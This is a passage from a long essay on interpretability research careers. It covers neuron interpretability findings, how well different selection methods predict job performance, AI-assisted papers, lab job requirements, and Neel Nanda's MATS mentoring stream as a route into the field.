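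The essay develops some of his earlier observations. While studying CLIP, he noticed that the negative values inside a neuron often mean something, even though the network replaces them with zero. He now counts a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these preliminary figures change with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one job.

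Cammarata attributes many of the apparent mixtures to how neurons develop in training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated. He traces this explanation to a neglected part of the 2021 CLIP article.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported more detailed experiments. Its co-authors included Cammarata and Thomas McGrath. McGrath was at DeepMind when he discussed the philosophy of science with Olah's team before "Zoom In". The experiments supported the view that neurons are understandable and that only a small share of them matter at any moment. In one model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons (7.8%) raised prediction error by just 2.9%.

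inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether this held for 23 other open models. The same allowed rise in error required 37.9% of the neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest. The share fell, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many of them for each word or piece of a word. Someone trying to explain a single prediction would therefore have more to read as models grow. This is a serious practical problem for Cammarata's optimism, but it doesn't show that the individual neurons have several unrelated jobs.

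*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports broader objections to the essay from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Hilton knows this kind of research well, having written a 2020 Distill article with Cammarata, Carter, Goh and Olah. His criticism and Cammarata's estimate can both be right, because a person may understand what most neurons respond to without understanding how billions of connections produce an answer.

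The essay nevertheless interested OpenAI, Cammarata's former employer. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

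## Judging candidates by their public work

Olah already knew the core of his OpenAI team, but other employers may have only one article with several authors to judge a stranger by. Psychologists have studied for about a century how well different kinds of evidence predict job performance. Their results support testing candidates on tasks from the job, but most of the jobs they studied were unlike research, and a published article is a looser test than the ones they used.

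### How well selection methods predict performance

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) combines 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. It reports each method's validity, which is the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by their supervisors. A validity of 0 means the scores predict nothing, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly.

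Most of these figures now look too high. Companies hire only some applicants, so the employees researchers can study may all have similar scores, which makes a test look less useful than it is. Researchers used to raise their estimates to compensate, often by too much, because about 80% of the studies tested existing employees whom the company had chosen in some other way. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set the 1998 figures beside the revised ones they had published in 2022. A dash means they give no revised figure.

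| Method | 1998 | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Scored past achievements | 0.45 | – |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | – |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Reference check | 0.26 | – |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Points for schooling and experience | 0.11 | – |
| Years of education | 0.10 | – |

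In a work sample test, candidates do part of the job, such as repairing faulty electric motors. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions, based on an analysis of the job, and score the answers in a fixed way.

If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a candidate who scores above average on a method with validity r will perform above average with probability

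1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

With the revised figures, this is 61% for a work sample, 64% for a structured interview, and 53% for years of education, which is barely better than a coin toss. Even good methods often pick the wrong person, so it makes sense to combine several. Sackett and colleagues calculated that a weighted combination of six common methods would reach a validity of 0.61.

Validity also varies a lot between settings. Structured interviews have the highest revised average, but their validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 even without the best and worst tenth of settings. Sackett and colleagues think some of this variation reflects how carefully employers design their procedures.

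### Why an article is not a work sample test

A blog or a *Distill* article is closer to what the table calls scored past achievements than to a formal work sample, because the author chose the task, took as long as they liked and may have had help. People in machine learning often call such work a sample, which is right in the everyday sense. To score past achievements, the employer first asks experienced supervisors what separates the best people in the job from the worst. Candidates then describe things they have done that show these qualities, and the employer scores each achievement against a scale of graded examples.

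The points method also looks at a candidate's past, but it gives a fixed number of points for each year of school or experience and ignores how well the person did. Its validity was 0.11, compared with 0.45 for scored achievements. A laboratory that counts a candidate's articles, readers or citations is moving towards the points method. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist and former department chair, repeats a saying in *How Will We Judge* (2026) that "Deans can't read but they can count", and adds that his computer science colleagues too often count papers as well.

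These findings apply only partly to research jobs. Schmidt and Hunter say their conclusions apply mainly to jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled manual work and mid-level office work. Their example for education is a semi-skilled job whose applicants have between 9 and 12 years of schooling, so it is almost no evidence of whether a PhD helps someone do research. Work sample tests also suit only people who already know the job, and very few people knew how to do interpretability research in 2017. Research performance can also take longer to judge, since it may be years before anyone can tell whether a researcher's best idea was right, while a supervisor can rate a welder within months.

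What probably does carry over is the advantage of methods built around the particular job, which Sackett and colleagues found did better on average than general measures of ability or personality. The gains from choosing well may also be larger in research. Schmidt and Hunter estimate the extra output per person, compared with hiring at random, as

validity × spread of output × average score of those hired.

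The spread is the standard deviation of output, which is about 19% of average output in unskilled jobs and 48% in managerial and professional ones. The average score of those hired is also measured in standard deviations, and is about 1.75 if the employer hires the top 10% of applicants. In a professional job, a method with a validity of 0.33 would then raise output by about 28%, and one with a validity of 0.10 by about 8%.

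### How much one outstanding article proves

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 people apply to a laboratory and 100 of them (1%) can do the job. Of these 100, 30% have produced an outstanding article, compared with 0.1% of the other 9,900. The laboratory then receives 30 outstanding articles from people who can do the job and about 10 from people who can't. An applicant with an outstanding article therefore has about a 75% chance of being able to do the job, compared with 1% for all applicants. But a laboratory that considers only applicants with such articles misses 70 of the 100 who can do the job.

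The result depends mainly on how rarely other people can produce such an article:

odds after seeing the article = odds before × (share of able people with one ÷ share of others with one).

Before anyone reads an applicant's article, the odds that the applicant can do the job are 1 to 99. If 30% of able applicants and 0.1% of the others can produce a good article, having written one multiplies those odds by 300, to about 3 to 1. If AI lets 2% of the less able applicants produce an equally good article, the multiplier falls to 15. Among 10,000 applicants, 198 who can't do the job would then produce such an article, compared with 30 who can, so an applicant who wrote one would have only a 13% chance of being able.

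AI may help able people too, including those who had the ideas but could not draw or program interactive graphics. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which 90% of able people now produce an outstanding article.

| | No AI help | AI helps only the less able | AI helps both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able authors | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Other authors | about 10 | 198 | 198 |
| Chance that an author is able | 75% | 13% | 31% |
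| Able applicants missed | 70% | 70% | 10% |

In the last case, asking for an article excludes far fewer good people, but an article proves much less than it used to, so the employer has to do more work to tell the authors apart. According to OpenAI's *Interview guide*, candidates there typically have four to six hours of final interviews. At five hours each, interviewing all the authors would take about 200 hours in the first case and 1,440 in the last.

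Further tests can restore much of the lost certainty. In the 13% case, suppose a live discussion of the article passes 90% of able authors and 10% of the others. About 27 able people and 20 others remain, so the probability that a remaining candidate is able rises to 58%. A joint project with the same pass rates would then leave 24 able people and two others, raising the probability to 92%. This assumes errors in the two tests are unrelated, which is optimistic, since someone who talks well may impress people in both.

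### What theorists did about AI-written papers in 2026

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. They feared a flood of papers, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their results. STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 conferences. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC listed 1,665. Machine learning has the same problem on a larger scale. Submissions to ICLR tripled in a year to 60,000.

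For 2027, STOC limited each author to five papers and required a video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main proof ideas and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but a listed author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video and ignore its production quality, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

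This rule separates explaining an idea from producing a polished object, a distinction Olah's early readers had little need to make. Good design is now weaker evidence about a candidate than it was in 2017. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) tells people looking for faculty jobs to have a well-designed website and notes that AI can help. A recorded talk is also limited as evidence, because the speaker can rehearse a script written by someone else or by an AI model, and nobody can interrupt with a question.

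Fortnow quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty who want university departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The candidate would choose the three, and the department would test how thoroughly the candidate understands them, for example in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard or a longer, more mathematical interview. The limit would give interviewers time to read the works they ask about. When Fortnow was a department chair, he asked each candidate for a single paper and was still not sure that someone always read it.

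Fortnow has little faith in the alternatives. Authors will word their AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, if they know that committees will judge them on these. Recommenders already praise candidates as highly as they can without lying, and AI now seems to write many of the letters. He also worries that departments will end up rewarding good prompting and access to more expensive models.

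In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Amit Harlev (2026), a PhD student in applied mathematics, urges committees to decide which activities they think will stay valuable as AI improves and to give these a lot of weight. Committees would name the activities in their job advertisements, so candidates would know what to practise.

### A procedure for employers

An employer can turn these findings into five checks, starting with the cheapest.

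Contribution statements and early drafts help show what a candidate did alone, but they may not show how much an editor contributed. It is better to ask the candidate about decisions that left no trace in the published version, such as which diagram they threw away or which experiment failed, and to ask a co-author the same questions separately. This identifies candidates who are taking credit, perhaps innocently, for the skill of an editor, a colleague or an AI model.

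The employer should check a candidate's claims by rerunning the code and then trying it on examples the candidate did not choose. If the candidate's article describes what a neuron responds to, the candidate can look at 20 new pairs of photographs and predict which one in each will activate it more. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Tests like this catch work that looks good but is wrong. Feature visualization had been in use for three years before Borowski and colleagues tested whether the pictures helped people predict a network's behaviour as well as ordinary photographs did. A failed claim need not rule a candidate out, especially if the candidate had already pointed out the weakness.

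An employer can **ask for an extension** of a candidate's published work. Madsen warned that his comparison of two networks might not hold for other data, so an employer could have paid him for a day to try it on a different text. Of the five methods, this is the closest to a work sample test, and it identifies people who can present a finished result but can't take the next step. It also shows how quickly someone learns, which OpenAI treats as a sign of high potential in people who aren't yet experts. Candidates should be allowed to use AI, since they would use it in the job, and should then explain the result in person without it. Different articles need different extensions, which makes candidates harder to compare, so the employer should decide how to score the answers before seeing any.

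Employers should test judgement in choosing problems separately from technique, such as programming, because a candidate may be good at one and poor at the other. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the best way to learn technique is to work closely with skilled people, particularly by pair programming, because much of it is hard to pass on any other way. An hour of pair programming should therefore also reveal technique that an article doesn't show. OpenAI's guide lists pair coding among its possible assessments.

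Olah explains research judgement by comparing ideas to investments. Researchers can work on problems that everyone agrees are important and get a result a week or a month sooner than somebody else would. Or they can try to "beat the market" by working on something that most of the field undervalues, as he did when he bet that people could understand neural networks if they put in enough effort. An interviewer can ask a candidate to name an undervalued problem and say what they know, or care about, that others don't. But interviewers may give high marks to people who share their opinions, and in 2014 most machine-learning researchers would probably have marked Olah down for his answer.

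An employer can work with a candidate on a short project for a week or two to see whether they ask for help, accept criticism and finish things, which an article doesn't show. The job tryouts that Schmidt and Hunter reviewed were much longer, typically six to eight months, and closer to Olah's internship at Google. They found that supervisors dislike dismissing mediocre people and gradually lower the standard to avoid it. An employer should therefore set the standard and the decision date before the project begins.

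A laboratory could also apply all five to people with PhDs. That would give it a fair comparison, which it can't get by testing only the people whose education it doubts. OpenAI describes itself in its guide as "not credential-driven", but a company can drop a degree requirement and still hire mostly people with degrees if its recruiters keep looking in the same places.

### Who gets left out

Good public work takes a lot of unpaid time. An outstanding *Distill* article often took 100 hours, which would take about five months for somebody with a full-time job and five free hours a week. A parent or carer might never finish. Olah had a fellowship to live on, and Madsen had his freelance work. A laboratory that replaces the PhD with a portfolio may be replacing one demanding requirement with another that, unlike the PhD, doesn't come with a stipend. Paying for the extension and the joint project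 helps only people who already have public work to show.

Work sample tests do not guarantee equal results across racial groups either. In the figures Sackett and colleagues collected, the average gap between White and Black people's scores was 0.67 standard deviations on these tests, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews. This is one reason to give a candidate's discussion of an article at least as much weight as the article itself.

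Employers also find it hard to notice whom they are missing. If a laboratory hires only people with outstanding articles and most of them do well, its managers may conclude that the rule works, although they don't know how the people they rejected would have done. Kahl (2026), in *The Candidates the Expert Never Sees*, argues that such a screen can confirm itself because each rejection prevents the organisation from collecting evidence about the rule. Anyone who judges the value of blogging by Olah's career risks the same mistake.

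Kahl proposes audits that measure whom a screen keeps out. In the invented example, the laboratory could give the extension task to some applicants who had no outstanding article. But only about one in 140 of these applicants is able, so a random sample of 50 would probably contain none, and the managers might wrongly conclude that the screen misses nobody. Kahl also proposes referral, which would let somebody pass a case on for further assessment. Established researchers do something similar when they recommend people they have worked with, although this mostly helps candidates who already know them.

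### The case for the PhD

Defenders of the PhD requirement can reply that a doctorate is training as well as a test. An article shows that someone succeeded once, perhaps with a lot of help. A doctoral student spends years choosing questions, abandoning bad ones and hearing from a supervisor where they went wrong. Olah thinks research taste depends on this kind of slow feedback. Most students also have to defend a thesis before examiners who can ask anything, and universities used this to test whether authors understood their own work long before STOC asked for videos.

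The weak link between years of education and job performance doesn't refute this argument, because it was found in other kinds of job, and years of education measure how long people studied rather than what they were taught. Schmidt and Hunter also found that education predicted success in job training, with a validity of 0.20, twice as well as it predicted job performance. This difference matters to a team that expects to teach its recruits most of what they need.

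A doctorate takes years, and people can get research training elsewhere, as Olah did with Nielsen and then at Google. If a candidate can already choose a good problem, carry out the work and explain it under questioning, the employer gains little by asking where they learned to do so.

AI makes a thesis weaker evidence of ability, as it does an article. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, writes that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics PhD thesis in a few weeks. Years of supervision are harder to fake, and a supervisor who has watched a student work knows things about them that no document can show. A laboratory with nobody free to teach therefore has a better reason to require a PhD than the Clarity team had, since Olah was mentoring its members.

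## Interpretability hiring since 2021

When Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020, people who wanted to do interpretability research had few places to apply. By 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employed interpretability researchers, as did the UK government's AI Security Institute, the company Goodfire and the non-profit laboratory Transluce. That year, in an 80,000 Hours interview with the head of DeepMind's team, Wiblin said the field had grown in four years from quite a small effort to one with hundreds of contributors. Most of the work is now on language models.

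### Three tests of whether the route scaled

Olah got a research post without a machine-learning PhD by showing his ability in other ways. More jobs don't necessarily mean that more people can do the same. Three tests separate the possibilities:

- Number: do more people enter research posts this way than before 2021?
- Share: do they make up as large a part of the teams as they did then?
- Repeatability: can a stranger follow the same steps with a fair chance of success, without a sponsor (an established researcher who uses personal discretion to open a place for someone)?

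A field can become more open to people without machine-learning PhDs by one measure but not by others. For example, if 3 out of 10 researchers had no such PhD in 2020 and 30 out of 300 had none in 2026, their number would have grown tenfold, but their share would have fallen from 30% to 10%. If all 30 were friends of somebody already on a team, someone without such a connection would have no better chance of being hired than before.

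Share is the hardest to measure because so few people's education is on record. If k of n people certainly lack a machine-learning PhD, and nobody has documented the education of another u, the true share lies between

k/n and (k + u)/n.

Thirteen people wrote the main early articles. One of them, Olah, is known not to have had a machine-learning PhD, and it is unknown whether the other twelve had one, so the share without one was between 8% and 100%. Almost any later share could therefore be either a rise or a fall.

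### What employers ask for

In recent job notices, none of the three big laboratories insists on a machine-learning PhD for interpretability work. Anthropic's minimum, even for scientists, is a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience". For its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* post, the company also asks for a strong research record in any field and some work on interpretability. Its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* post is for people with at least five to ten years' experience building software. Its *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* post involves building secure computing systems for the researchers and requires no research experience.

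OpenAI and Google still mention PhDs in their job listings for interpretability researchers. OpenAI asks for a PhD or research experience in computer science, machine learning or a related field for its *Researcher – Interpretability* role. Google accepts a PhD or "equivalent practical experience" for its *Research Scientist, Mechanistic Interpretability, Special Projects* role, but requires candidates to have submitted at least one scientific paper.

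Google DeepMind has lower hiring requirements for its safety engineers, some of whom work on interpretability. The London version of *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists language model interpretability as one of the company's hiring priorities. An American version posted three weeks later has the same minimum requirements.

| Post | Education | Research | Engineering |
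|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research scientist | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | Strong record in any field, some interpretability | Python |
| Anthropic, research engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | Some work on empirical AI projects | 5–10+ years of software |
| Anthropic, infrastructure engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent mix of training and experience | None | Significant experience of secure, large-scale systems |
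| OpenAI, researcher | PhD or research experience | Experience in AI safety, interpretability or similar | 2+ years of research engineering |
| Google, research scientist | PhD or equivalent practical experience | At least one paper submitted | Building machine-learning systems |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent practical experience | Has worked with research teams | 3 years of software or machine learning |

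The OpenAI and Google rows and the Anthropic infrastructure row come from job boards' copies, which may lag behind the companies' own pages.

The wording of OpenAI's and Google's job notices for scientists has hardly changed since Leike described DeepMind's in 2018, and the companies still don't explain what counts as equivalent to a PhD. The job board that copied OpenAI's notice tagged it "PhD", so applicants without one who relied on the tags might never read the line saying they can apply.

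Anthropic's stated requirements are more open, but its request for a strong research record probably excludes more people than its degree requirement does. Most people with such a record built it during a doctorate. A physicist with ten papers and a weekend interpretability project fits the description far better than a self-taught 21-year-old with a good blog. Olah, whom Anthropic names as the team's research lead, would have struggled to qualify in 2014.

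The engineering requirements are a problem for newcomers too. Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, says one of the most common reasons his team turns down seemingly promising researchers is that their engineering isn't strong enough. Researchers at a big laboratory have to change a large program that hundreds of colleagues also use. Someone who has only written short experiments alone has had no chance to practise this.

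This makes engineering the easier way into interpretability for experienced programmers. Anthropic's infrastructure job resembles the one that OpenAI's safety team advertised in 2018 for a software engineer with no machine-learning experience, except that Anthropic wants significant experience running secure systems. The new hire would work alongside the interpretability researchers and could learn the research from them.

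Employers still value the skills that made the early group unusual, though they rarely list them first. Anthropic wants scientists who like writing up their results, including experiments that found nothing, and one of its sample engineering projects is an interactive visualization of how a language model connects the words in a text. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, a job notice for related safety work, includes the ability to build interfaces for visualizing data. Both companies mention these among many other items.

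### Interpretability as a product team

In 2025 Google DeepMind set up a small applied interpretability team. Its recruiting post, *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team Is Hiring*, shows how far some interpretability work has moved from studying curve detectors. The team aimed to make models in actual use safer by reading their internal activity, and its favourite example of a simple tool was the probe.

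A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as its input. To build one, researchers collect the list of numbers h that some layer produces for each of many texts, and label the texts, for example by whether the user is planning a cyberattack. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b, so that

w · h + b

is positive for the dangerous texts and negative for the rest. The result is cheap to calculate while the model is running. A probe can raise an alarm without explaining much about how the model works, and the team acknowledged that some people wouldn't call this interpretability at all.

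The ideal candidate had experience in machine-learning engineering and some hands-on interpretability research. The call named no degree, although applicants still had to apply through the company's ordinary job notices for scientists and engineers. Its writers expected a recruit to spend about half the time on new research and half on applying existing methods. They warned that the recruit would have much less freedom than a PhD student and would sometimes do tedious engineering. They promised to drop any technique that did no better than a simple alternative, such as rewriting the model's instructions.

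A portfolio of beautiful explanations would be weak evidence that a candidate could do this job. A public project that compared a probe with three simpler methods, and reported that one of them outperformed the probe, would be much stronger evidence.

### Physicists, astronomers and a paused PhD

In an appeal for applicants around 2023, Olah said that most members of his new team at Anthropic had come from other careers, in physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualization and software engineering. He wanted people who had deep experience in science or engineering and had seriously engaged with interpretability, for example by reproducing a published result. One member had been an astronomer until about a year earlier. Another had paused a PhD to join full-time and found it hard to imagine going back.

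This is good evidence that the team didn't require a machine-learning background. It is weaker evidence about hiring people without doctorates, because physicists and neuroscientists who change fields often have one. A colleague of the astronomer joked about the "ridiculous fraction" of Anthropic's staff who were former physicists, and three of the seven people he counted as founders had physics PhDs. Many of these recruits therefore had a PhD, but in another subject. The person who paused a PhD joined without one, but had already won a place on a doctoral programme and received some of the training.

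*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of the field by more than twenty people from laboratories, start-ups, charities and universities. Its long author list might offer evidence about hiring without machine-learning PhDs. "Mechanistic" interpretability usually means work, in the tradition of the circuits articles, to identify the computation a network performs.

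The survey lists its authors' employers but not their degrees. Nanda, one of the authors, has an undergraduate degree and no PhD. The education of the other authors, over 95% of the list, must be recorded as not documented. Several of them work at universities and probably have doctorates, though not necessarily in machine learning. The share of authors without a machine-learning PhD could be anywhere from under 5% to 100%, so the survey is no more useful for the share test than the early articles were.

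### Publishing without a journal

Newcomers after 2021 had better materials than Olah did, and they no longer needed to publish in a journal to find readers. In August 2020, a writer known only by the pseudonym nostalgebraist had already shown this was possible with a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. The post introduced the "logit lens", a way of watching a language model form its prediction.

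A language model passes a list of numbers through many layers, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the list and multiplies it by a large table U, which gives every word or piece of a word in the vocabulary a score. The lens applies this final step too early. If h is the list after some middle layer, the lens calculates

scores = U · rescale(h)

and shows which word the model would have chosen if it had stopped there. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a reasonable guess often appeared in the middle layers, and later layers refined it.

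The idea takes a few lines of code to implement, needs no training and works on a model that anyone can download. Readers could check it in an afternoon without knowing the author's name or education. It became a standard tool, which makes it one of the clearest examples of an outsider's post being judged entirely on its content. But because the author is anonymous, the post is not evidence that such work leads to a job.

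Since then, researchers have made this kind of project much easier to start. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a free code library for reading and changing a language model's internal numbers. Callum McDougall wrote much of ARENA, a set of free coding exercises that starts with building a small language model and moves on to the main interpretability methods. One of these, activation patching, tests whether part of a model matters by copying its activity from one run to another.

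For example, a researcher might give a model the sentences "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and measure how much higher it scores "Paris" than "Rome". Suppose the difference is 4 for the first sentence and −4 for the second. The researcher runs the second sentence again, but replaces the output of one layer with its output from the first. If the difference rises to 2, that layer has restored

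(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 75%

of the original preference for Paris. These numbers are invented, but a beginner can do the real experiment on a small model in a day. The answer is a number that somebody else can check, which makes it easier to assess than an interpretation of a picture.

Nanda advises beginners to spend at most a month of full-time work on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each, before attempting research in sprints of a week or two. He thinks good public work is the best credential a newcomer can have, and that competent readers don't care whether it came from a famous university or a stranger.

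He is describing how he judges people, and he wants more people to enter the field. He also says this level of skill is often enough for an academic lab, while most industrial labs expect much stronger engineering. Free courses have probably increased the number of people who can do a first project far more than the number who can get a job at Anthropic.

### Neel Nanda's route to DeepMind

Nanda is the best-known person to have risen to the top of the field since 2021 without a PhD. He says in *About Me* that he graduated in pure mathematics from Cambridge in 2020, after interning at the trading firms Jane Street and Jump Trading. He then spent a year learning about AI safety through three more internships, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind, and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI.

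Nanda's first interpretability job was at Anthropic, under Olah. He left to do independent research and wrote TransformerLens, partly because the free tools available outside the company frustrated him. He also made a glossary of the field's jargon and a YouTube channel where he explains papers and records himself doing research. DeepMind later hired him as an individual researcher. A few months after he joined, the team's leader stepped down and he took over, "by accident", as he told 80,000 Hours. He was 26 when he gave the interview and had been in the field for about four years.

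When asked how he had achieved so much, he joked that the most important thing was not wasting five years on a PhD. He credits his success mostly to luck, because he entered a tiny field just before it grew and soon became one of its most experienced people. He also enjoys managing people, which he says many researchers do only grudgingly, and he agreed to lead the team without knowing whether he would be good at it.

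Nanda's public work probably helped him at DeepMind, since he had already written a widely used tool when he joined. It can't have helped him get his first job, at Anthropic, because he wrote the tool after he left. Before joining Anthropic, he had earned a strong degree and interned at three organisations that studied AI safety, including DeepMind. He also learned from Olah in person, as Olah had learned from Nielsen. His career shows that someone without a PhD can lead a team at a large company, but someone unknown to the field with only a blog would find much of it hard to copy.

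People with no degree at all are still very rare among documented cases. Gabriel Petersson, a Swedish programmer who says he never finished high school, became a researcher at OpenAI after several years as a software engineer at start-ups. He worked on the video generator Sora, not on interpretability. His hiring, like Ziegler's, is easier to explain by programming experience than by published research.

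### A twelve-hour entrance test

Nanda now tells everyone who emails him for mentoring to apply to MATS (originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a fellowship in AI safety research. Fellows work with an established researcher for about three months. Each mentor or group of mentors runs a "stream" with its own research focus, and Nanda's stream takes people twice a year.

In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, Nanda asks candidates to research an interpretability problem of their choice for about 12 hours and send him a report. They may take up to 20 hours, plus two more for a summary. He looks for a clear hypothesis with evidence for and against it, and says the ideal application teaches him something new. He provides past successful reports and a long list of suggested problems.

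Nanda's 20-hour task is much closer to a true work sample test than a published article is, because all candidates have the same time limit and the same kind of task, and Nanda judges them by the same standards. Candidates choose their own problem, so the task also tests some of the judgement that a set exercise would miss. It can't prove that a candidate kept to 20 hours or worked alone.

The selection then continues in stages:

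1. About 32 people join an online exploration phase of five weeks. They spend the first three part-time, learning and trying small projects.
2. For the last two weeks they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint, and Nanda chooses largely on the results.
3. About eight go on to a 12-week research phase in Berkeley, California, where each pair writes a paper.
4. Many stay for another three to twelve months to finish it or write a second.

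About one in four people who start therefore reach the research phase. Nanda doesn't say how many people apply, so an applicant's odds of reaching that phase are unknown. If 320 people applied, for example, they would spend a total of 3,840 hours on their reports, or 480 hours for each of the eight final places. That is twelve 40-hour weeks, as long as the research phase. Nanda knows that the task is a lot to ask, and says he designed it to be useful even to those he rejects.

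The programme pays a stipend in every phase, which removes one of the barriers that kept people from writing for Distill. But people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time for the exploration phase, its events take place in the early evening in Britain, and the final phase requires moving to Berkeley. Nanda warns that the competition is also stressful.

Nanda meets each pair in the research phase for 90 minutes a week, or 18 hours over the twelve weeks. He sees the projects while they can still change, which Distill's editors often did not. He says his main contribution is to provide research taste until scholars develop their own, by helping them choose a problem, design an experiment or abandon a dead end. These decisions take an expert very little time.

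### Who gets in, and where they go

Nanda has listed the backgrounds of the 33 scholars in his four most recent cohorts up to summer 2025. The descriptions are brief, but they cover a much larger share of people than the survey's author list does.

| Education | Scholars | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning PhD, finished or in progress | 10 | Nine students or recent graduates, one postdoctoral researcher |
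| PhD in another field, finished or in progress | 2 | A physics student, a neuroscience postdoctoral researcher |
| No PhD | 10 | Seven undergraduates, three master's students |
| Not documented | 11 | Five software engineers, three independent researchers, two traders, one entrepreneur |

By the earlier formula, between 36% and 70% of them had never begun a machine-learning PhD. Nobody on the list is on record as having no degree and not studying for one. They were trainees, so the figures show who can get into the stream, not whom the laboratories hire.

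Some scholars arrived with almost no experience, while others, including Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, already had several strong papers. In the summer 2025 cohort, MATS 8.0, five of the eight scholars had done little interpretability before. Almost all recent scholars have published a paper at a leading conference as joint first author.

In the three years to mid-2025, Nanda mentored about 50 junior researchers. He said that seven of his MATS alumni had interpretability jobs at the frontier laboratories and two others led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. If the 50 includes all nine, about 18% had reached one of these places. The rest had not necessarily tried and failed to get such jobs, since some had only just finished and others may have preferred a university or a start-up. It's also unclear how many of the nine would have got their jobs without Nanda's mentoring, though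 Conmy might well have, given his earlier papers.

People who don't reach the research phase may still benefit. In MATS 8.0, five of them found another mentor in the programme, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. The median participant rated the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, but participants may overrate it after working hard for five weeks.

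MATS as a whole is much larger, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort across all areas of AI safety, according to its *Stream–applicant matching*. The programme recruits many mentors, so it avoids the limits Olah faced as a single mentor at OpenAI. The number of places still depends on how many established researchers are willing to give up several hours a week.

### Has MATS become a credential?

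For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS said it was looking for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook", including technical people with no machine-learning experience. But a selective training programme soon starts to serve as a credential, much like a university degree. An employer with a thousand applications may find it easier to look for "MATS" on a CV than to read every applicant's projects.

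Nanda's standard reply means that strangers who want his attention have to go through the programme. He also says a mentor's reference is very helpful, especially if the mentor knows the people who are hiring. Someone who was rejected, or couldn't spend three months in Berkeley, applies for the same jobs without the programme on their CV or a mentor's reference.

The strongest evidence for the worry comes from Nanda's own team. He hired Conmy, who now runs DeepMind's applied interpretability work, and Engels joined the team in 2025. Nanda had supervised both of them, so he knew far more about their work than he could have learned from an interview. Dean had the same advantage when Google offered Olah a full-time job. Candidates still need a sponsor, but MATS lets them compete for one they don't already know.

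That is still a big change for anyone without contacts. Olah met his sponsors through friends, a seminar in Toronto and a talk at Google, whereas a candidate today can find the closing date, the task and examples of good answers online. In November 2025, Nanda's call for the summer 2026 stream went out on DMANET, a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, most of whom had presumably never met anyone in interpretability. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) again advertised about 32 exploration places.

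As a credential, the fellowship also takes much less time than a doctorate. Applicants risk 12 to 20 hours and can try again in the next cohort, while a PhD takes four to six years by Nanda's estimate. He admits that a doctorate gives students much more independence, along with practice in setting their own research agenda, which is harder to get in a company. A 12-week project under a mentor who helps choose the problem can't teach as much of this. An employer who needs someone to lead a new line of research has reason to prefer the candidate with the longer record, wherever they acquired it.

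Nanda, much like Olah, advises looking for a mentor who has time rather than one who is famous. He suggests writing to a paper's first author, who usually did most of the work, or to someone who joined a team in the last six months.

### Applicants with AI assistants

Nanda encourages candidates to use language models for their MATS applications because he wants to see how well they do research with the tools they would have in practice. Candidates remain responsible for the result, and he rejects reports that read like careless machine writing. In 2025 he thought the models were often worse than experts in a field but about as good as junior people, and that they made a new field much easier to enter.

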